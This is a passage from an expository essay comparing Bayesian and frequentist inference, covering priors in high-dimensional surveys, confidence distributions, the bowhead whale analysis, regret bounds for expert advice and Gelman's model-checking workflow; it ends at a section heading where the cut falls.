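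Sims also suggested assuming that θ is smooth, so that people with similar facts have similar rates and each test is informative about many untested people. This works well when there are only a few facts, but with very many, nobody in the sample is similar to anybody else. In *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, Ritov gives the example of a million points scattered at random in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1. From a typical point, the nearest other point is likely to be more than 1 away, farther than the centre of the ball. Robins and Wasserman conclude that the assumption helps only if θ is extremely smooth, and that it then introduces a large bias.

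The Bayesian can also let her prior for θ depend on π. According to Datta and Polson, Sims suggested dividing the range of π into segments and giving each its own rate, and Jayanta Ghosh proposed a similar grouping. The example has only two values of π. With a flat prior on each group's rate, the posterior means are 406/452 (0.90) and 6/52 (0.12), and their average is 0.51. The posterior standard deviation is 0.023, smaller than the Horvitz–Thompson standard error.

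Other priors of this kind are much less natural. Ritov and colleagues construct one in which the log-odds of the condition, for someone with a given π, are centred on τ/π, where τ is a single unknown number. They chose this form because estimating τ then leads back to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. In the example, the estimate of τ is about zero, so the estimated rate is 0.5 in both halves of the population. This gives the correct average, but the true rates in the two halves are 0.9 and 0.1. Ritov and colleagues acknowledge that the prior is tailored to the overall average and fails for other questions, such as the rate among people with a high chance of a test.

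Simpson keeps π out of the prior and brings it in afterwards. The population consists of many groups with unknown means, and the prior gives each mean a normal distribution centred on zero. He uses the posterior to predict the results of new surveys with the same testing probabilities. In an enormous survey, the number of people tested in a group, divided by π, equals the number of people in the group, so he can write the predicted population average as a sum in which each group's posterior mean has the weight (number tested)/π. Putting the actual numbers tested into this formula gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, apart from some shrinkage towards zero. Simpson argues that this breaks no Bayesian rule, because an analyst always needs outside information to connect parameters to a population, and here the sampling design provides it.

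The last step is the weak point. In the enormous imaginary survey, counting a group's members gives the same result as counting its tested members and dividing by π. In the real survey, a group may consist of one person, who had a 0.1 probability of being tested and was tested. The first method counts her once and the second counts her ten times. Bayes' theorem gives no reason to choose the second method. Under Simpson's prior, the posterior mean of the population average is the unweighted version, in which every group without a test result stays at zero. Simpson admits that the posterior wasn't needed for this problem and that he wouldn't go to so much trouble in practice. In his own survey work, he models how the groups are related.

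### Frequentist pursuit

Robins and Wasserman use the term "frequentist pursuit" for manipulating a Bayesian analysis to force an answer with good frequentist behaviour. "There is nothing wrong with it, but why bother?" they ask. In their view, an analyst who wants to remain a Bayesian in this example has to accept that her posterior will not converge to the truth.

This seems a fair description of Sims's rescaled data and of the prior with log-odds centred on τ/π. Nobody would think of either without first knowing the Horvitz–Thompson formula. It is less fair to the prior that gives each value of π its own rate. Someone who doesn't know whether the design is related to the condition can express that uncertainty by letting the rates differ. The test results would support that choice, since 90% of the people tested in one group and 10% in the other have the condition. Her estimate is more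 precise than the simple frequentist one, and she also gets correct rates for both groups.

In Ritov's version of the example, the researcher has reason to think the sampling probabilities are unrelated to the outcome, because somebody chose those probabilities to save money on a different survey. She might allow for a weak relationship, but he argues that an honest prior of this kind would keep her estimate too close to the unweighted average. To match the frequentist estimate, she would have to allow a relationship of any strength, which isn't what she believes.

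How much a weak relationship between π and the outcome matters depends on the size of the survey. Suppose the rates are 0.55 for people with a π of 0.9 and 0.45 for people with a π of 0.1. The true share is still 0.5, but the Bayesian who ignores π gets 0.54 on average. With 1,000 people she is overconfident, because her 95% interval contains the truth only about 57% of the time. She would seldom notice the problem from the data, since a standard test would detect the difference between the two groups in only about a quarter of such surveys. Yet her typical error is 0.046, about the same as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's 0.048. With 4,000 people the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is clearly more accurate, with a typical error of 0.024 compared with her 0.041.

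In Datta and Polson's simulations, too, different methods did better in different conditions. They used samples of 100 people, with testing probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. When the rates had no relationship to these probabilities and ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the mean squared error of Li's Bayesian estimator was about a fifth of that of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. When the rates rose with π, Li's estimator was too high on average, and the estimator that groups people by π was the most accurate.

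### Priors that depend on the question

Ritov and colleagues think the survey is one case of a general difficulty with very large models. They consider both Bayesians whose priors state their beliefs and pragmatic Bayesians who use priors to generate good procedures. Both kinds draw all their conclusions from a single posterior. The posterior mean of a sum is always the sum of the posterior means, so a Bayesian who estimates each part with a small bias has to accept the accumulated bias in the total. A frequentist can instead use one method for the parts and another for the total.

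One example uses two pictures that came with a software package, a simulated jet of fluid and an X-ray-like image of a spine. Random noise was added to each pixel of the first picture, and a Bayesian method then cleaned it up, using a prior that treated the pixels as independent draws from one normal distribution. The cleaned picture had a mean squared error about 65% lower than the noisy one. But when the pixels were used to estimate a weighted sum, with the brightness of the spine image as the weights, the noisy pixels gave a typical error of 1.04 and the cleaned ones gave 19.01, almost all of it bias. The pictures are unrelated, but each has large light and dark areas, and these happened to overlap.

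A Bayesian could fairly object that the prior ignores the well-known similarity between neighbouring pixels in a picture. Ritov and colleagues reply that in other large problems the analyst may not know which unknowns are neighbours.

Ritov gives a simpler example in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*. An analyst wants to estimate a weighted sum of many unknowns, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and knows nothing about how they are related. She has one measurement Xᵢ of each, with a normal error of variance 1/n, and she knows bounds on each μᵢ, which narrow as i increases. For example, suppose there are 10,000 unknowns and n is 10,000, so that each measurement has a standard error of 0.01. Let μᵢ lie between −1/i and 1/i, and let its weight in the sum be i^(−1/4). Beyond the hundredth unknown, the bounds are tighter than the standard error.

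A frequentist can add up the weighted measurements. The result is unbiased, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights divided by 10,000, which is 0.02, so the standard error is 0.14.

The Bayesian gives each unknown an independent flat prior between its bounds. The uncertainty in the measurement of the thousandth unknown is ten times that unknown's largest possible size, so she gives the measurement almost no weight and estimates that μ₁₀₀₀ is close to zero. She does much the same for all the later unknowns. If positive and negative values balance out, as her prior implies, this works very well, and her typical error for the sum is only about 0.04.

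Now suppose that every unknown is positive and equal to half its upper bound, so that the true sum is 2.10. The frequentist estimate still averages 2.10. The Bayesian estimate averages about 1.6, and its posterior standard deviation is still about 0.04, so she is confident in a wrong answer. Most of the shortfall comes from the unknowns after the hundredth. Each of those 9,900 errors is at most 0.005, but they add up because they all have the same sign.

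Ritov's repair is a prior that makes each of the later unknowns equal to its weight in the sum times one shared unknown multiplier, which has a flat prior. The weighted sum of their measurements then contains all the information in the data about that multiplier, and the Bayesian estimate for this part becomes the frequentist one. But the weights come from the analyst's question and have nothing to do with the unknowns. If her next question were about the sum of the same quantities with alternating signs, she would need a prior in which neighbouring unknowns had opposite signs. Ritov leaves it to the reader to say "what world view is represented by this prior."

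A less contrived prior, one that someone might really hold, would handle this case. The Bayesian could suppose that the unknowns share a tendency, of unknown strength, to be positive or negative. The early measurements are precise enough to reveal this tendency, and she could then apply it to the later unknowns. This prior would not help if only the later unknowns leaned one way, because no single measurement of them is informative and the early measurements would show no tendency.

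Ritov and colleagues also prove a theorem that favours the Bayesian. If an estimator exists that converges uniformly to the truth, the posterior from any prior will converge at the same rate, except on a set of parameter values to which that prior gives probability zero. The Bayesian can therefore say that she goes wrong only in cases she had ruled out, but in a very large model an ordinary prior rules out a great deal. To show this, they drew values from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was random, and calculated the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean. For a normal distribution this is three times the squared variance. In the simulated samples it was below 2.5 times the squared variance in 82% of draws of five values, 27% of draws of 50 and 0.25% of draws of 500. Someone who chooses a normal prior for 500 unknowns therefore gives almost no probability to sets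 of values with slightly thinner tails, probably without having any opinion about them.

They also show that a single prior can, in principle, serve several purposes, although the analyst has to know them when she constructs it. Ritov concludes that such priors cannot express beliefs, since what someone thinks about 10,000 quantities should not depend on which sum she is about to calculate. A Bayesian could answer that nobody has a complete opinion about 10,000 quantities, and that someone who has to write one down will take most care over the features that affect her question. A prior that leaves one particular sum uncertain may describe her ignorance more accurately than the independent flat priors that made her almost sure of it.

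## Frequentist methods that replace the prior

A frequentist who declines to state a prior opinion about 10,000 quantities still has earlier evidence to use, and a single interval conveys little of what she found. In a chapter written in February 2002, Schweder and Hjort propose frequentist counterparts to the prior and the posterior. Like Bayesians, they want a distribution for the parameter that later data can update, but they also want every interval taken from that distribution to have its stated coverage.

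### Pivots and confidence distributions

They start from pivots. A pivot is a quantity calculated from the data and the parameter of interest that has the same probability distribution whatever the true parameter values are. Suppose a study estimates an effect μ as x, with a normal error and a known standard error s. Then (μ − x)/s is a pivot, because it has a standard normal distribution for every μ. It is below 1.645 in 95% of repeated studies, so μ is below x + 1.645s in 95% of them. The same argument gives a limit at every other level, and together these limits form the confidence distribution

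C(μ) = Φ((μ − x)/s).

C(μ) is the confidence that the true effect is at most μ, and it is also the p-value for testing that hypothesis. Over repeated studies, C at the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and this property defines a confidence distribution.

For Gelman's study, with an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 1, C(0) is 0.16, so the confidence in a positive effect is 84%. The flat prior gave the same number, but confidence doesn't translate into betting odds. If the true effect is zero, 16% of studies will report at least 84% confidence in a positive effect. If the researcher has to estimate the standard error from ten observations, the pivot has a t-distribution, and the 95% interval widens from (−0.96, 2.96) to (−1.26, 3.26).

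For a normal variance, take the laboratory that weighed a hundred objects twice. W, the total of the squared differences divided by two, was 400. W/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom (the distribution of the sum of 100 squared standard normal variables), whatever σ and the true weights are. The confidence distribution is therefore

C(σ) = P(χ² > W/σ²).

It gives a median of 4.03 for σ² and a 95% interval from 3.09 to 5.39. The Bayesian with a prior proportional to 1/σ got the same interval, because differentiating C with respect to σ gives a confidence density proportional to σ^(−n−1) exp(−W/2σ²), which is also the Bayesian's posterior. *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial (BFF) inferences using confidence distribution* (2020) lists Bayesian posteriors among the ways to produce confidence distributions. The frequentist needed no prior on σ, but she had to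 notice that taking differences removes the unknown weights.

Fisher published distributions of this kind in 1930, calling them fiducial, and insisted that they were probability distributions like any other. Some statisticians consider this his biggest blunder. *Confidence distribution (CD)* (2007) describes the modern version as a "Neymanian interpretation" of his idea, which keeps the coverage but not the claim that these are ordinary probability distributions.

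In some models the analyst can remove nuisance parameters by conditioning. Suppose a city rebuilds twenty road junctions and counts accidents in the year before and the year after. Each junction has its own unknown accident rate, and rebuilding multiplies every rate by ψ. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, then given the two-year totals, each accident falls in the second year with probability ψ/(1 + ψ), which doesn't depend on the junctions' own rates. With 25 accidents before and 15 after, the confidence that ψ is at most 1 is the chance of more than 15 heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin, plus half the chance of exactly 15, which comes to 94%. The half is a correction for whole-number counts, and it makes the result approximate. Schweder and Hjort show that, for a large family of standard models, no other valid confidence distribution is more tightly concentrated around the truth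 than one built this way. But if the city chose these junctions because they had just had a bad year, accidents would probably have fallen anyway, and conditioning does not correct for that.

### Turning old results into likelihoods

An analyst who has the likelihood from each of several independent data sets can combine them by multiplying the likelihoods. Published studies usually report an interval instead, or at best a confidence distribution, and a confidence density is not a likelihood. In the weighing example, the likelihood is proportional to σ^(−n) exp(−W/2σ²), and the confidence density has an extra factor of 1/σ.

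The extra factor hardly matters in one study of a hundred objects. But suppose a hundred laboratories with the same kind of scale each weigh one object twice, and someone multiplies their confidence densities. The product then includes the factor a hundred times and is proportional to σ^(−200) exp(−W/2σ²), which peaks at σ² = 2 when the true variance is 4. The product of the likelihoods peaks at 4. A Bayesian who multiplied a hundred published posteriors would make the same mistake by counting the prior a hundred times.

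To recover a likelihood from a confidence distribution, the analyst has to know how the original result would have varied if someone had repeated the study. Schweder and Hjort call this information the probability basis. They illustrate the need for it with an earlier study whose confidence distribution for a parameter ψ is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8, and describe three experiments that would each produce this distribution.

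| How the study's result varies | Likelihood between 0.4 and 0.8 | Likelihood of ψ = 0.78 relative to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| An error of fixed size around ψ | constant | 1 |
| An error that grows in proportion to ψ − 0.4 | proportional to ψ − 0.4 | 1.9 |
| A normal error on a transformed scale | exp(−z²/2), where Φ(z) = (ψ − 0.4)/0.4 | 0.26 |

Someone who adds new data to this study will reach different conclusions depending on which experiment produced the uniform distribution. The frequentist therefore needs more information than the Bayesian, who could use that distribution as her prior without asking where it came from. The Bayesian's advantage is partly an illusion, because if the distribution summarises earlier data, using it as a prior amounts to assuming whichever older prior would have turned those data into a uniform posterior. She hasn't chosen that older prior, which is flat for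 the first experiment and proportional to 1/(ψ − 0.4) for the second.

Schweder and Hjort want researchers to publish the whole confidence distribution and its probability basis. When the basis is missing, an analyst can assume a normal one and use −z²/2 as the log-likelihood, where Φ(z) = C(ψ). They warn that this may mislead when the earlier study contained little information. They would still allow an earlier distribution that is only somebody's judgement, as a penalty that pulls the estimate towards that judgement.

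Frequentists also don't have to add information about a parameter when nobody knows anything about it. A flat likelihood expresses no information, and it stays flat if θ is replaced by its square root, so it avoids the old objection that a prior flat for θ is not flat for the square root of θ.

*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* uses this freedom in an analysis of eleven trials of drugs meant to reduce bleeding after childbirth. Six trials reported the average blood loss in each group and its standard deviation. The other five reported only how many women lost more than 500 millilitres. If blood loss is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, we can use such counts to estimate the drug's effect divided by σ, but not the effect itself. Adding up all eleven log-likelihoods makes it possible to estimate the effect, because the first six trials provide σ. The drugs reduced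 blood loss by an estimated 83.7 millilitres, with a 95% interval from 73.1 to 94.4. The analysis has no prior for σ or for the average loss in each trial. It assumes a normal distribution with the same σ in every trial, which is a strong assumption if a few women bleed far more than the rest.

### The bowhead whales

The main example in Schweder and Hjort concerns the bowhead whales that Native Americans hunt off Alaska. The International Whaling Commission has to judge how many the hunters can safely take. In a simple model, the stock changes each year by

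growth − catch = 1.5 r P [1 − (P/K)²] − catch,

where P is the current stock, K is the stock in 1848, when commercial whaling began, and r measures productivity. Growth is fastest when P is about 58% of K. At that size, hunters can take a share r of the whales every year without reducing the stock. The catches are on record, so K and r determine the stock in every later year.

David Poole and Adrian Raftery had already analysed this model with a Bayesian method. They had priors for K, r and the 1993 stock, and survey data on that stock and its recent growth, about 3% a year. Schweder and Hjort turned the three priors into likelihoods, added the data and calculated confidence distributions. The table gives medians, with 95% intervals in brackets.

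| Quantity | Prior | Confidence distribution | Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in 1848 | 14,997 (8,263 to 30,348) | 13,017 (10,932 to 16,085) | 14,346 (12,057 to 17,980) |
| Productivity, % a year | 2.11 (0.96 to 3.94) | 2.75 (1.57 to 4.25) | 2.13 (1.13 to 3.33) |
| Stock in 1993 | 7,800 (5,252 to 10,348) | 8,117 (7,027 to 9,207) | 8,196 (7,072 to 9,322) |
| Recent growth, % a year | none | 2.61 (1.45 to 3.77) | 2.04 (1.05 to 3.18) |

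The two methods nearly agree on the 1993 stock, which the surveys measured directly, but they disagree about productivity. At the most productive stock size, hunters could sustainably take 27 or 28 of every thousand whales a year according to the frequentist median, and 21 according to the Bayesian median.

The frequentist analysis includes a correction for bias. Even a correct model can give biased estimates if it is non-linear, as when squaring the 100 observations inflated their sum, or has nuisance parameters, as in the weighing problem. Nobody can work out the bias of the whale estimates by algebra, so Schweder and Hjort used the bootstrap, simulating new data from the fitted model and re-estimating everything a thousand times. On a square-root scale, the original estimate of r was 0.1634 and the simulated estimates averaged 0.1611. The method therefore underestimates by about 0.0023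 when the true value is 0.1634, so they raised the estimate by that amount, to 0.1657. The correction increases estimated productivity from 2.67% to 2.75%.

This correction explains little of the gap between 2.75% and the Bayesian 2.13%. More of it probably comes from how each method combined the sources. There were three priors but only two free parameters, and the obvious Bayesian method fails here because its answer depends on how the analyst writes the equation connecting the three quantities. Poole and Raftery therefore "melded" the priors, essentially by taking their geometric average. Schweder and Hjort object that averaging wastes information. Suppose four independent sources each put the 1993 stock at 7,800 with a standard deviation of 1,300. Their geometric average still has a standard deviation of 1,300, but multiplying the four likelihoods reduces it to 1,300/√4 = 650.

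The smaller figure is correct only if the sources are independent. If four experts had all read the same survey report, together they would know no more than one of them, and 1,300 would be right. A Bayesian who knew the sources were independent would also multiply their likelihoods, so the objection applies to melding, not to Bayes' theorem. The whale results also depend on an assumption about how hypothetical earlier data would have varied. Poole and Raftery had not recorded the probability basis of their priors, since Bayesians don't need it, so Schweder and Hjort assumed a normal basis for all three "for simplicity". That assumption is hardly easier to check than a prior.

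### Where exact answers run out

Exact pivots exist only for a limited class of models. Schweder and Hjort discuss an economic study of Norway that estimated how much weight a monetary index should give to interest rates relative to the exchange rate. The weight is the ratio of two regression coefficients, which were estimated as 0.349 and 0.163. The usual test statistic for a ratio isn't a pivot, because it doesn't always increase with the ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the weight ran from zero to infinity. The second estimate is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, so an enormous ratio is consistent with the data.

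For the Norwegian data, C starts at 0.025 when the ratio is zero and never rises above 0.962, so no informative statement can have more than 93.7% confidence. The 95% interval therefore contains every possible value, and it seems absurd to have only 95% confidence in such an interval. Schweder and Hjort advise researchers to report the statements that the data support. A Bayesian with a proper prior would get a finite 95% interval here, but its upper limit would come largely from the prior, like the pharmacologist's estimate from a single blood sample.

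Confidence distributions are also hard to extend to several parameters. In Stein's example, each of the 100 means has an exact confidence distribution, normal with mean xᵢ and variance 1. Anyone who treats these as probability distributions and derives one for T, the sum of the squared means, will overestimate T, just as with flat priors. The frequentist has to start again from S, the sum of the squared observations, whose distribution depends only on T. When S is 100, she has 48% confidence that T is zero and 95% confidence that it is below about 28. These statements have the right coverage, but the largest mean needs a separate analysis. Schweder and Hjort concede that joint confidence distributions exist only in special cases, and that "life is easier" for the Bayesian, who gets every answer from one posterior.

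When no exact method is available, frequentists rely on approximations. The simplest treats the estimate as normal, and its coverage errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A bootstrap that corrects for bias and for changes in the standard error came very close to the exact answer for the ratio of two standard deviations, even with samples of only five and ten observations. A researcher can run a bootstrap without much insight into the model, so this part of the frequentist approach doesn't require analytic work.

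### Guarantees without a model

Confidence distributions depend on a model of the data. In the blog post *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argues that frequentists can do without one. His example is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but hears recommendations from N people before each race. Steinhardt measures success by regret, the bettor's total loss minus that of the adviser who turns out to be best. The method makes no assumption about how the races are related, and it even allows an opponent to choose the results to cause trouble.

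A standard method gives each of the N advisers a starting weight of 1/N. After each race, it multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate fixed in advance and every loss lies between 0 and 1. The bettor then picks an adviser to follow at random, with probability proportional to weight.

The proof follows the total weight through T races. If the best adviser loses L in all, that adviser's weight alone ends at e^(−ηL)/N, so the total is at least that. The total also shrinks whenever the bettor can expect to lose, and Hoeffding's work on bounded variables implies that it ends no higher than e^(−ηM + η²T/8), where M is the bettor's expected total loss. Comparing the two limits gives

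M ≤ L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

With η = √(8 ln N/T), the regret is at most √(T ln N/2). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this result from a 2006 book by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. For a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the regret is at most about 322, or 0.032 a race. A thousand times as many advisers would raise this limit by about 15%, because it depends on N only through ln N.

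According to Steinhardt, the frequentist assumes that at least one adviser is good and promises to do almost as well as that adviser. The Bayesian promises to do at least as well as any other method, assuming that the prior generated the data, which Steinhardt thinks is very rarely true.

But he also notes that one version of his method is ordinary Bayesian updating. In that version, the advisers state probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that an adviser gave to what happened. With η = 1, the method multiplies each weight by that probability, as Bayes' theorem does. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) makes the same point about Bayesian model averaging. This version has a much stronger guarantee. The combined forecast gives the whole sequence of results at least 1/N of the probability that the best adviser gave it, so the total regret is at most ln N, or 20.7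 for a billion advisers, however many races there are. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, derive the same limit of (ln N)/T a round. A Bayesian therefore has this protection even if all her models are false.

When losses are 0 or 1, the two methods differ, but the frequentist one still has a Bayesian interpretation. With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the learning rate η is 0.129. For yes-or-no predictions, this gives the same weights as a Bayesian would assign if she believed that exactly one adviser has any insight and that this adviser is right 53.2% of the time. If she planned 100,000 predictions, she would have to believe the adviser is right 51% of the time. Her opinion of an adviser shouldn't depend on how many predictions she plans to make, so the learning rate, like Ritov's prior for a weighted sum, comes from analyzing the problem rather than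 from belief.

The equal starting weights are a choice too. *The concentration game* (Balsubramani, 2026) treats Bayesian updating and the regret of this method as two sides of one identity, and describes the starting weights as a prior. An adviser who starts with weight w instead of 1/N contributes ln(1/w) to the limit in place of ln N, so the bettor does better if she trusted the right adviser from the start. Steinhardt extends the method to all possible computer programs, where equal weights are impossible, so he has to penalise longer programs, as a Bayesian would by giving them a lower prior probability.

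### What a regret bound leaves out

If every adviser predicts poorly, the bettor will too. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, considers advisers whose losses are coin flips. Over 10,000 races, every method loses 5,000 times on average. The best of a billion advisers will have lost about 300 fewer times by luck alone, so the bettor's regret is close to its limit even though no method could have done better. That adviser has been right about 53% of the time but will be right half the time from then on. Perdomo and Recht point out more generally that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

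A worst-case guarantee can mean very little. Suppose a forecaster has to give an upper limit each day for some quantity and wants the limit to hold on 95% of days. She can name the highest possible value whenever her record so far is at or below 95%, and the lowest possible value otherwise. After 10,000 days her record will be within 0.01 percentage points of 95% whatever the data, and she never has to look at them. Perdomo and Recht rule out this trick by requiring the right coverage within many subgroups of cases, but someone still has to choose the subgroups.

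Stucchio objects, in a reply to Steinhardt titled *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, that doing well against an opponent is a matter of game theory. This is too sweeping for forecasting, where the guarantee also covers data with no opponent behind them, but it is fairer as a comment on estimation. The method adjusts its weights using the loss from every round, which a bettor can work out once the race is over. The whaling commission can't work out its losses because it will never find out how many bowheads there were in 1848.

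## Whether Bayesian modelling is automatic in practice

The objection's first claim, that Bayesians reduce modelling to assigning priors, is about how people work, so no theorem can settle it. Gelman's imaginary critic complained of an "automatic inference engine". Gelman himself answered that a Bayesian analysis involves formulating a model, fitting it to data and checking the fit. Fitting gets most of the attention, and software does most of it. But he denied that the whole procedure is automatic, because the hard part is constructing a realistic model and judging how well it fits.

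Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues divided the three stages into many smaller steps in *Bayesian workflow* (2020). On their textbook's website, *Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), they call the result a flexible framework and "not a checklist or cookbook".

### A regression from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to know how a newborn's weight depends on the length of the pregnancy. It has the weights of twenty babies, four from each of weeks 37 to 41. The analyst's model is a straight line with normal errors:

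weight = a + b × (week − 39) + error.

Here a is the average weight at 39 weeks and b is the gain for each extra week. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume she knows the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 kg.

She first gives a and b normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, which look harmlessly vague. Before using the data, she runs a prior predictive check, drawing values of a and b from the priors and using them to simulate babies' weights. Half of the simulated weights are negative. At 41 weeks, a third are above 10 kg, and only a tenth are between 0.5 and 6 kg.

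She knows that babies born at 39 weeks weigh about 3.3 kg and gain roughly 0.2 kg a week, so she centres the priors on those values, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. Now 95% of the simulated weights lie between 1.6 and 4.2 kg at 37 weeks and between 2.4 and 5.0 kg at 41 weeks. She can repeat this step as often as she likes, because it uses no real data.

The vague priors would have done little harm here, since data on twenty babies are enough to outweigh them, but such priors do more damage in larger models. Gelman and colleagues simulated a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, with 100 people and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 on each coefficient. With two yes-or-no predictors, the share of "yes" outcomes varied widely between simulations. With fifteen, the share was usually close to 0 or 1, so the priors together implied that nearly everyone would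 have the same outcome. As with the sum of squared means, examining the priors one at a time would not reveal this.

Next, the analyst fits the model to simulated data. She draws a and b from the priors, simulates twenty weights, fits the model and sees where the true values fall in the posterior. She repeats this a thousand times. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, simulation-based calibration, which records the share of posterior draws below the true value in each simulation. If the program fits the model correctly, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1.

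This step catches mistakes that are easy to overlook. If she entered the error variance, 0.16, where the program requires the standard deviation, 0.4, the program would run without an error message, but the 95% intervals for the slope would miss the true slope in 42% of the simulations.

Passing this test doesn't mean that the data are informative, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out. If all twenty babies had been born at 39 weeks, the slope's posterior would be the same as its prior, and the calibration would still be perfect. The analyst also has to check how much narrower the posterior is than the prior.

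She now fits the model to the real data. The posterior mean of the slope is 0.25 kg a week, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.35. For a posterior predictive check, she draws lines from the posterior, simulates twenty babies from each and compares them with the real ones. The lightest real baby weighed 1.6 kg, and only about one simulated set in a hundred contains a baby that light. She checks the records and finds that this baby has a twin, who weighed 2.3 kg. Both were born at 37 weeks.

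She adds a parameter for twins, with a prior that they weigh about 0.5 kg less than single babies born in the same week of pregnancy, give or take 0.5. The slope falls to 0.18, because the twins had pulled down the early end of the line. About a quarter of the simulated datasets now include a baby of 1.6 kg or less.

In this example the prior is a small part of the modelling, and the most useful step was looking up a baby's records. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, acknowledges that simulations like these take effort, because the analyst has to specify the whole process that generates the data, but recommends them because they involve thinking about the problem. The software didn't require any of this, though. If she had typed in the vague priors and stopped, it would have given her a slope of about 0.27 and a narrow interval.

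### Learning by testing models

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that good Bayesian analysts learn by proposing a model, working out what it implies and looking for ways in which the data contradict it. They reject the common view that Bayesian learning consists of listing the possible hypotheses, giving each a prior probability and letting the data shift probability from one to another. Shalizi, a statistician, is not a partisan of Bayesian methods.

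They start from the fact that the models are false. In social science, they say, an analyst with enough data could reject any model now in use. Bayes' theorem can't repair a false model, because it only redistributes probability among the possibilities in the prior. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the values that come closest to the truth in terms of likelihood, but these may not be close for the quantity that matters. The analyst's first model didn't allow for a difference between twins and other babies, so thousands more births would have given her a very precise slope that was still distorted by the twins.

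Gelman and Shalizi illustrate their account with Gelman's research on income and voting in the United States. He and his colleagues began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income had the same effect in all of them. When they graphed the survey responses against the model's curves, the two didn't match. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters is much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, this model failed too when they tried to estimate voting by ethnic group, and they had to allow for more complicated patterns. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

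On this account, the prior is one of the model's assumptions, and the analyst can test it along with the rest because it influences the simulated data. Gelman and Shalizi treat it more as a smoothing device than as a statement of belief. This is a good answer to the charge that a prior replaces modelling, at least for people who work this way. But Gelman and Shalizi also report having met, more than once, Bayesian statisticians of the kind the critics have in mind, who had no interest in checking a model's fit because they regarded their models as subjective.

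### Judging a prior with its likelihood

If a prior is part of the model, an analyst can't tell whether it is harmless by looking at it alone. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, give the example of 75 trials with an unknown chance of success. If 40 succeed, a flat prior gives an estimated failure rate of 46.8%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 46.7%. If all 75 succeed, the estimates are 1.3% and 0.7%, so the choice of prior changes the answer by about a factor of two.

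Their main example is a 2007 paper, "Beautiful parents have more daughters". In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among those of other parents, with a standard error of 3.3. With a flat prior, the probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%. But the share of girls among births is very stable, at about 48.5%, and differs by only about half a percentage point between black and white Americans. A normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a point, which allows for differences of that size, gives a posterior mean of 0.2 points and a 64% probability that the difference is positive.

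With three thousand people, a flat prior would work well for a difference of 5 points or more, but for a difference of less than one point the data are what Gelman and colleagues call "laughably weak". To see this, the analyst has to compare the standard error with the size of a plausible effect, and no general rule for choosing priors can replace that comparison. Gelman and colleagues conclude that she should ask whether the prior and the likelihood together could produce the kind of data she expects, as the hospital's analyst did.

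This way of choosing priors conflicts with the idea that a prior describes what someone believed before thinking about the experiment. Gelman and colleagues accept the conflict. They explain it by saying that every prior is an approximation and the experiment determines which parts of the approximation matter.

### Changing the model after seeing the data

The medical statistician Stephen Senn thinks this flexibility is incompatible with the philosophical advantages claimed for Bayesian inference. In *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong*, Senn (2012) criticises researchers who claim those advantages without following the rules of Bayesian inference. For Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of probability as personal belief, a prior contains everything a person believes, and data can only update it. Senn infers that no possible results should make a true Bayesian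 want a different prior. If they do, the prior was wrong, and it would have been wrong even if the data had not revealed the problem. On this view, a Bayesian can't go "back to the drawing board", so model checking isn't allowed.

The hospital's analyst breaks this rule. If the lighter twin had weighed 2.4 kg, she probably wouldn't have opened the records, and she would have kept a model she now considers inadequate. Senn pointed out in 2008 that changing a model in this way weakens the argument from coherence, because people who may replace their probabilities at any time can also back out of their bets.

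Changing a prior to suit the data can also make the results overconfident. In the earlier example with one normal observation x and a normal prior, both with variance 1, the 95% credible interval was x/2 ± 1.386. If an analyst centres the prior on x after seeing it, the interval becomes x ± 1.386, which contains the true value only 83% of the time, whatever that value is. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling*, an introduction to the subject, also warns that choosing priors for their fit to the data can produce spurious results.

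In his blog reply to Senn, Gelman agrees that de Finetti's programme is impossible. He thinks expecting people to write down a full subjective prior is as silly as expecting them to look at the data and write down the posterior. He objects to the idea that a prior can't be refuted because it expresses its owner's beliefs. He treats both the prior and the likelihood as assumptions that the analyst states clearly and abandons if they fail.

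Bayesians who reply this way can keep model checking, but they give up Savage's argument that consistent people must act as if they had a prior. They then have to defend Bayesian methods by their results, like any other methods. Gelman and Shalizi largely accept this in their *Rejoinder* to critics (2013). They grant that other ways of stabilising estimates could have produced similar results in their applied work. They also accept Senn's point that a model chosen for its fit doesn't have the same statistical properties as the whole procedure of fitting, checking and revising, and say they don't know how much this matters.

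### Checks that use the data twice

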